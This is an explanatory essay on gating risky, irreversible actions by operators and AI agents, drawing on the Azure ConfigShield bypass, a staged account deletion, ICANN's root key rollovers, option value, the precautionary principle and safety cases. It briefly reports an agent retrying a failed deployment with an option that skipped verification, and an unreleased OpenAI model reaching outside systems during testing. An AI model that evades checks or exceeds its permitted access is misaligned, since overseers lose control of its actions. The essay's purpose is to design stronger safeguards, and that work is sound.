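A gate can correctly block an action and still fail if someone then bypasses it. This happened at Azure Front Door in October 2025. On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in Microsoft's control software, which produced faulty configuration data. The ConfigShield protection system stopped the data from spreading, but someone then bypassed it, which led to an outage on 9 October.

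Two days later, engineers cleaned up the stuck data by hand, using a procedure that bypassed ConfigShield. The faulty data then spread beyond the canary sites and crashed servers at some other sites, according to Tiwari and colleagues. Microsoft reports an availability impact of about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that nobody can bypass the protection, even for internal maintenance. Any clean-up must now pass through the same stages and health checks as an ordinary change. This prevents a repeat, but it could leave engineers unable to act if the protection system breaks during an emergency.

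The UT Austin lecture allows an emergency override but requires stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards. These measures make an override easier to investigate, but they don't make the action safer. An override could reasonably skip the wait for an approver but keep the stages and health checks. Like any other approval, it should cover one exact action and expire soon afterwards.

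Agents try to get around checks too. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent whose software deployment failed a preliminary check tried again with an option that skipped verification. An agent should therefore never hold override credentials. According to the lecture, a gate that blocks an action should return the reason, the current state of the system and a corrected request that a person can consider. At Azure, a clear explanation of why the data was stuck might have led the engineers to treat it as dangerous instead of as clutter.

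### The account clean-up

All four steps of the clean-up affect 200,000 accounts, so they all fall in the right-hand column of the decision table.

| Step | Class | Outcome | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the accounts as dormant | R1 | Run in stages | Nobody in advance, but the database team gets a notice |
| Email the owners | R4 | Ask first, then run in stages | Head of customer support |
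| Delete the accounts, with a restore period | R3 | Ask first, then run in stages | Head of customer support and the administrator who would restore them |
| Erase the accounts permanently | R4 | Ask first, then run in stages | The same two people |

The agent can flag 1,000 accounts, wait overnight to see whether another program reacts to the flag, and then flag the rest. For the emails, the approver should see the exact text and the number of recipients, and the agent can start by sending the question to 1,000 random owners.

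The two people who approve the deletion see a plan for all the accounts. The plan follows the three-stage schedule from the previous section, which begins with 1,000 accounts and a week's wait. The administrator should ask for a restore period of 90 days instead of 30, so that very few complaints arrive after it ends.

The approval covers a fingerprint of the list and of the plan. It has to last for the whole job, so a 15-minute limit would not work. The deletion tool's last-login check still protects owners who return in the meantime. The job stops if support records a third complaint, if the complaints inbox goes offline or if a test restore fails.

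If approvers are no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, they would miss the faulty rule about six times in seven. An automated reviewer that looks for actions the user didn't authorise would probably miss it too, because the company asked for exactly these deletions. But the first stage wrongly deletes only about 20 accounts, and at least three of their owners will almost certainly complain within the week. The third complaint stops the job before it deletes the other 3,980 accounts whose owners still want them, and the administrator restores the accounts already deleted. The corrected list needs a new approval because its fingerprint has changed.

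## Actions whose effects are both worldwide and slow

The account clean-up can go wrong without disaster because the company can delete 1,000 accounts, hear from their owners within weeks and still restore everything. Some actions may not allow a small trial that can be undone. The decision table would send them to a person for approval, but that person would have little evidence for judging them.

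### Four failures

An action belongs to this class if four defences fail at once:

1. Nobody can try it on a part first, either because it has no parts or because a part would behave differently from the whole.
2. Harm becomes visible only after the change is everywhere.
3. By then, so much depends on the change that nobody can undo it at a bearable cost.
4. No model that someone has tested against real outcomes predicts the harm.

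The first failure rules out a staged rollout, the second an observation window, the third an undo and the fourth a simulation. If even one of these still works, the operator can base a safeguard on it. For example, the Cloudflare changes of late 2025 reached every server before anyone saw a problem, but engineers could still restore the old settings within hours.

The test should apply to the best available way of carrying out an action, which may not be the first one proposed. If the company erased all 200,000 accounts outright in one afternoon, most complaints would come too late and nobody could restore the accounts. That is a reason to reject the plan, but it doesn't put the clean-up in the class, because the company could do it in stages with a restore period.

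### Which actions qualify

Suppose an agent chooses training documents for the successor to a model that 100 million people use, and its choices make the successor slightly more likely to give bad financial advice. Each document seems harmless. The successor replaces the old model everywhere, and the losses are spread so thinly that nobody connects them for years. By then the successor may have chosen the training data for the next model, and other developers may have trained their models on text it wrote.

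The developer has several ways to detect or reverse a flaw here, even though the action looks like a clear member of the class. It can compare small models trained with and without the agent's choices, release the successor to 1% of users first, and keep the old model ready to restore. The action fails all four tests only if the flaw is absent from small models and takes years of wide use to show, and the developer has already scrapped the old model, which is entirely its own choice.

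Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fails the third test outright. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. But the developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can also strip the safeguards from a private copy and measure what that copy can do. If the model is no more capable than those already public, how people have used those models gives a further indication of how they will use this one. Publishing such a model is irreversible, so a person should approve it, but it doesn't belong to the class. Publishing a model far more capable than every public one comes closer to belonging, because there is no comparable model to learn from and a trial on the developer's servers can't show what people will do with copies that nobody monitors.

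A shared technical standard can also usually be changed gradually, even though it works only if everyone follows it, because people adopt the new version one by one while the old version keeps working. ICANN (2026), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, asked for comments on a proposal to change the method that produces the signatures at the root, the top of the naming system. There is only one root, so ICANN can't try the method on a few users. But other people's use had already served as a trial, since the new method had overtaken the old one among the domains that sign their records, and all major signature-checking software supported it.

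A standard comes closer to having effects that are both worldwide and slow if manufacturers build it into equipment that nobody can update. Mathematicians might take ten years to find a flaw in an encryption method, and a trial in one city would show only that the equipment works.

In the table below, an action in this class has four "no" entries. The entries are judgements, and someone who knows a particular case well might change several.

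| Action | Useful partial trial | Sign of harm before full spread | Workable undo | Tested prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account clean-up in stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent chooses training data, developer keeps the old model | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Same, but the flaw is absent from small models and slow to show, and the old model is gone | No | No | No | No |
| Publishing weights like those already public | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
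| Publishing far more capable weights | Partly | No | No | No |
| New signing method at the root | Yes, by others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption method fixed in hardware | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Only one row has four "no" entries, and the developer could have avoided that by keeping the old model. The full class is therefore probably small, and an operator who believes an action belongs to it should first check whether someone has removed a defence that could have been kept.

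### Replacing the internet's root key

ICANN's replacement of the key that secures the domain name system (DNS) is the best-documented example of a change that nobody could test on part of the system first. DNS turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers, often run by internet providers, look up the names for users. Many resolvers also check digital signatures on the answers, using an extension called DNSSEC.

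The chain of signatures ends at a single key, the root key signing key, and every resolver that checks signatures stores a copy of its public half. If ICANN begins signing with a new key while a resolver trusts only the old one, the resolver rejects the answers and its users can't reach websites by name. ICANN cannot switch keys for only 1% of the internet, because every resolver relies on the same root.

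ICANN first signed the root in 2010 and promised to replace the key after five years. It eventually scheduled the replacement for 11 October 2017. It planned to publish the new key alongside the old one months ahead, so that resolvers could add it automatically. A resolver can add a new key to its trusted keys if it receives the key with a valid signature for 30 days.

There was no standard way to find out whether resolvers had done so until April 2017, when engineers finished a protocol that lets a resolver report which keys it trusts. The engineer who began the work recalls in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that he thought it was probably too late to affect that year's key replacement.

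According to ICANN (2017), about 12,000 internet addresses sent reports in September 2017 showing which DNS root keys they trusted, and about 5% of the resolvers reporting had only the old key. On any one day the figure was 6% to 8%. On 27 September, two weeks before the planned key change, ICANN postponed it for at least three months. ICANN still trusted the old key's security, so it saw no operational pressure to go ahead.

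The delay grew to a year, and in that time ICANN learned that many of the reports were misleading. ICANN's *Minimal User Impact Expected From Root Zone Key Signing Key (KSK) Rollover* describes two of the causes. One popular resolver program reported its keys even when it wasn't checking signatures, so a key change could not have broken it. A VPN product, which routes a user's traffic through another network, kept reporting the old key from new addresses, so a single deployment looked like many unprepared resolvers. Wes Hardaker, a researcher at the University of Southern California, traced the second problem, and the vendor updated its software.

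The reports also counted resolvers, while ICANN needed to know how many people would lose service. APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, used online advertisements to make people's devices perform test lookups, which revealed the resolvers those devices relied on. APNIC combined these results with the reports and estimated that the change would harm 0.05% of internet users.

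That estimate was an extrapolation, and ICANN had already accepted that it couldn't get an exact count. ICANN's *Plan for Continuing the Root KSK Rollover* (2018) says that staff often could not tell which resolver had sent a report, and that the operators they did identify often didn't respond. It also says that discussion with the technical community had produced no specific measurable criterion for stopping the change.

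In public comments summarised by ICANN (2018), its Business Constituency, which represents business users, asked for a further delay until ICANN had better information. It suggested, for instance, waiting until resolvers supported the sentinel, a newer test that lets a user's device check whether its resolver trusts the new key. Two weeks before the new date, APNIC's *Measuring the KSK Roll* (2018) reported early results from that test, in which 99.93% of users whose resolvers supported it used resolvers that trusted the new key. But resolvers that support a new test are likely to run recent software, so this figure is little evidence about neglected resolvers.

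ICANN's board approved the change on 16 September 2018. ICANN's *Proceeding with KSK Rollover* (2018) gives the reasons. The expected harm was well below a "community-specified threshold" of 0.5% of users, and the people affected should be able to fix the problem easily. Further delay was also risky, because if equipment makers came to think the key would never change, they might build it into systems that are hard to update, and the next attempt would break more.

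The 0.5% threshold seems to contradict the statement in the plan that nobody had set a criterion for stopping. This is probably because the community had chosen 0.5% as the threshold for reversing a change already made, and the board reused it to judge the forecast.

ICANN switched keys on 11 October 2018. More than two weeks later, it had heard of only a handful of affected resolvers, and as far as it knew, all had recovered. It had also heard of two internet providers with outages that might have been related (*The Recent KSK Rollover*, ICANN, 2018). According to ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), none of the problems came near the threshold for reversing the change. In *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019) agreed that users had no major problems but found much to improve in the process. Their team included Hardaker and Duane Wessels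 of Verisign, which runs some of the root servers, so it was not wholly independent of the work it assessed.

Resolvers without the new root key would have stopped working within days, and ICANN could have gone back to the old key, which it kept published until January. The root key change was therefore not in the class of four failures. The case shows how an operator can prepare for a change that it can't test on part of the system first, but it is much weaker evidence about harm that takes years to appear.

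In January 2019, ICANN marked the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to delete it. According to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019), everyone involved expected a non-event. Before the switch, resolvers asked Verisign's root servers for the keys about 15 million times a day. That number rose to about 75 million after the switch and, after the revocation, climbed to 1.15 billion by 21 March, nearly 7% of all the queries those servers received. The preparation had measured only whether resolvers trusted the new key, so it could not have predicted the reaction of badly written software to the old key's retirement.

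ICANN allowed much more time for the second replacement. It published the newest key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it 21 months later, on 11 October 2026 (IANA, *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*). Before the change, Wessels and Arends (2026) reported in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that more than 95% of the resolvers sending reports trusted the new key, and that 3.5% still held the key from 2010, seven years after it was revoked. Holding a revoked key does no harm by itself, but it shows how long a setting can survive in systems that nobody maintains.

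On 15 October 2026, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). ICANN next plans to revoke the previous key on 11 January 2027, the step that set off the flood of queries in 2019.

### Moving an action out of the class

ICANN used two methods that also work for other actions. The first was to measure readiness. For example, before an agent switches off an old version of an interface that customers' programs call, it can count the programs still using that version over a full billing cycle. The company can require that fewer than, say, 0.5% of customers still use it. The company should set that limit before it sees the count, because people find it easy to defend whatever figure they already have. It can also switch the old version off for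 ten minutes on a weekday and see who complains. Operators call this a brownout, and it gives early evidence of harm that would otherwise appear only after the real change.

The second method is to run old and new side by side. While both keys were in the root, a resolver could learn the new one without losing the old. A developer can likewise keep the old model available for two years after releasing its successor, so that customers can switch back if a flaw is found. This fails if every customer has rebuilt its products around features that only the successor has, because they can no longer switch back. Running two versions also costs money and can create a security problem, since an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the older, weaker version of a standard.

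A third method, which was impossible at the root, is to leave a comparison group untouched, as in a staged rollout, but for years instead of hours. The comparison can reveal harm spread too thinly for any one victim to notice.

The group has to be large. Suppose that in a year 1 in 1,000 users of the old model loses money by following its advice, and that the successor raises the rate to 1.1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 extra victims a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, the developer needs an untouched group of about

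(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 784,000 people,

if everyone else gets the successor. A group of 10,000 would be useless, because the developer would expect 10 victims in it and 11 in an equally large group of other users. With 784,000 people, the group is still less than 1% of all users. Somebody must also record the losses in both groups, or even a perfect comparison would reveal nothing.

The group may also be exposed indirectly, because its members will read articles and emails that other people wrote with the successor's help. If the harm spreads through such text, it reaches both groups and the difference between them shrinks. The comparison then measures only the effect of using the successor directly.

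Sometimes the operator can also make the harm appear sooner, as Microsoft did by making Azure's configuration processing synchronous. In the training-data example, the developer might train three generations of small models, each choosing data for the next, and look for flaws that grow with each generation. This takes months instead of years, although results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

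### What waiting is worth

Delay is the obvious response to an action that nobody can try, simulate or undo. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing the average gain with the average loss makes irreversible actions, such as building on wild land, look too attractive. The comparison leaves out the chance to learn more before deciding, and so to decide better. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

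Suppose an action gains 10 if it is safe and loses 50 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 0.1. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

That is more than zero, so an operator who had to choose today between acting and never acting would act. Now suppose the operator can wait a year at a cost of 2. If it learns the truth in that time, it will act only if the action is safe, so waiting is worth

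0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7.

Delay has no benefit if the operator can learn more only by acting, because it will know no more in a year than it does today. It will then face the same choice, worth 4, but will have lost 2 by delaying, so waiting is worth 2.

The same numbers show what the other defences are worth.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
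| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 7 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| Spend the year on a trial with 1% of the system, which reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 2 | 6.95 |
| Act now, with an undo that limits the loss to 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

The trial is worth almost as much as learning the truth without acting, so losing it matters a great deal for this class of actions. A good undo is worth even more, because the operator can act at once and still avoid most of the harm.

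Real information is seldom complete. Suppose a year of study gives a warning in a share *d* of the harmful cases and a false alarm in a share *f* of the safe ones, and the operator acts only if there is no warning. Waiting is then worth

2 + 5*d* − 9*f*.

If the study raises no false alarms, it has to catch at least 40% of harmful cases for waiting to be better than acting now. If it raises a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, it has to catch at least 76%. Waiting for a noisy warning can therefore be worse than acting now. ICANN might have found this if it had simply obeyed the 2017 reports, but it used the year to investigate them.

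In 2017, ICANN could get information from the reports, the operators it could contact and APNIC's advertisements. By September 2018, a further delay would have let it collect the sentinel results, but nobody knew how long most resolvers would take to support that test. Waiting was also becoming riskier, because more equipment might come to depend on the old key. The Business Constituency was right to tie its request to a specific source of information, but the board's decision to go ahead was still reasonable.

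Anyone who asks to delay an agent's action should therefore specify what the operator expects to learn, who will find it out and by when, rather than just calling for caution. If a flaw appears only after years of wide use, waiting another year before release won't reveal it unless someone spends that year building a test for it.

### When the loss would be ruinous

In the calculation, five gains of 10 make up for a loss of 50. But some losses make further gains impossible. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that such cases need a different rule. Under their rule, if an action is suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof is on the people who propose the action.

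Their reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each action has a chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent actions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each action carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 37% after 1,000 actions and below 1% after 5,000. A reviewer who considers each action separately could find the risk acceptable every time and still make disaster nearly certain. This matters for agents because they can propose actions far faster than people can.

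Taleb and colleagues apply the rule narrowly. They think ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear energy because its possible harm is comparatively limited and well understood, but they consider genetically modified crops a risk to the whole world.

The best-known objection to precautionary rules is that inaction carries risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made it in *Laws of Fear* (2005), before Taleb and colleagues wrote. Banning a drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. A rule that forbids every step with a possible risk of serious harm therefore forbids both the drug and the ban, and gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people believe the rule guides them only because they notice some dangers, usually the new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

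The root key had this structure. Changing it might have cut people off, but keeping it would have left the internet relying on an ageing key that was becoming harder to replace.

Taleb and colleagues' version avoids part of the objection because it applies only to ruin. Leaving things as they are usually causes losses that people can estimate and survive. For example, if a developer keeps its old model for another year, customers miss some improvements. The rule gives a clear answer in such cases because only one option risks unlimited loss. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against the worst catastrophes, so the two positions partly overlap.

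If inaction could also be ruinous, the rule again supports both acting and not acting. A developer might argue that its successor is needed to defend against attacks by other people's models, and a reviewer would have to judge that claim on its merits. The rule also requires someone to decide which suspicions to take seriously. Almost anyone can imagine a path from a new technology to worldwide disaster, and it is very hard to be nearly certain that an action is safe when its effects take decades.

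Genetically modified crops illustrate the second difficulty. Farmers in some countries have grown them since the 1990s while others have grown few or none, which provides a rough comparison group. The uneventful record is weak evidence about rare disasters, although many scientists regard it as good evidence of safety. If a disaster had a constant 10% chance of striking each year, 30 years would still pass without one about 4% of the time, so the record alone does little to rule out annual risks below 10%. Confidence that the annual risk is one in a million has to come from biology, and the dispute is over how far to trust that knowledge.

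The rule seems most useful for a gate when the status quo is tolerable and the suspected harm has a plausible mechanism. It is least useful when delay leaves people exposed to a known danger, as it would have with Cloudflare's protection against the React flaw.

### Deciding without a trial

After all this, it may still be impossible to move a few actions out of the class. For an agent that chooses training data, as for the account clean-up, approving calls one at a time would be pointless because no single choice would look dangerous. The decisions that matter are whether to train a model on the whole selection and then whether to release that model. The agent can prepare the selection, but its credentials should not let it start the training run or the release.

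A safety case is one way to prepare that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The writer of a safety case breaks a main claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions that would invalidate the argument if they were false.

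For the training-data example, the main claim might be that the successor will not cause more harm than the old model. It could rest on four narrower claims:

- Small models trained with and without the agent's choices behave alike on a stated set of tests.
- What holds for the small models also holds for the large one.
- The developer can put the old model back within a day, for at least two years.
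- An untouched group of 784,000 users would reveal a 10% rise in financial losses within a year.

Reviewers can check much of this before the decision by repeating the comparison of small models, watching a rehearsal of the switch back and inspecting the calculation of the group's size. They can't directly check the second claim, because it is a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet.

The main objection to safety cases for this class of action is that, if no tested model predicts the harm, the case has to rest on untested predictions. A well-organised document may make those predictions look better supported than they are. Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case depends on ten independent claims and reviewers are 97% sure of each, they should be only about 74% sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9% sure of the whole case, they would need to be about 99.99% sure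 of each claim.

The objection is sound, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. In the example, the third and fourth claims are that an undo exists and that someone would notice harm in time. If they hold, the action isn't in this class, and a mistake in the second claim becomes survivable. A safety case is strongest when most of its evidence shows that harm would be noticed in time and could be undone. If the whole argument depends on an untested prediction, writing it down at least makes that plain, and the people deciding can refuse to allow the action.

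In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had tightened the isolation and permissions of its research systems because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted the run on 28 August.

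Requiring the argument before training makes sense for slow harms, because by release the developer has already chosen the data and spent the money, and has a strong reason to go ahead. It also makes the objection harder to answer, because reviewers have only smaller models and forecasts to work from instead of a finished model they can test.

Independent review can expose weak claims that the author has stopped noticing. ICANN published its data on unprepared resolvers and asked outsiders to help explain it, and a university researcher traced the VPN problem. Its board also asked three advisory committees for their views, and it received a list of the main objections with a reply to each. ICANN's record of recommendations shows that advisers had urged it years earlier to build a shared test environment, set objective limits on acceptable breakage and prepare a way to reverse the change.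 Reviewers of a safety case need the same access to data, enough time to use it and the freedom to publish a dissent, though even then they can't supply evidence that nobody has.

The final decision should belong to a body that is accountable for the result. ICANN's board voted on a public resolution and recorded its reasons, noting that a minority of the technical community disagreed. A company's board is less suitable when most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company, because the company gains if the action succeeds but bears only part of the loss if it fails. This is an argument for involving a public authority. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. A company's support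 for regulation doesn't determine who would judge its safety cases or whether that judge could reject them.

If the body is not convinced, it should refuse and leave the present arrangement in place. Sunstein's objection applies here too, so the body should state what people lose by the refusal. It should also name the evidence that would reopen the question and assign someone to look for it. In the training-data example, that could mean using models the developer has already trained to test whether flaws in small models carry over to large ones. Without such work, the body would face the same choice a year later with no new evidence.
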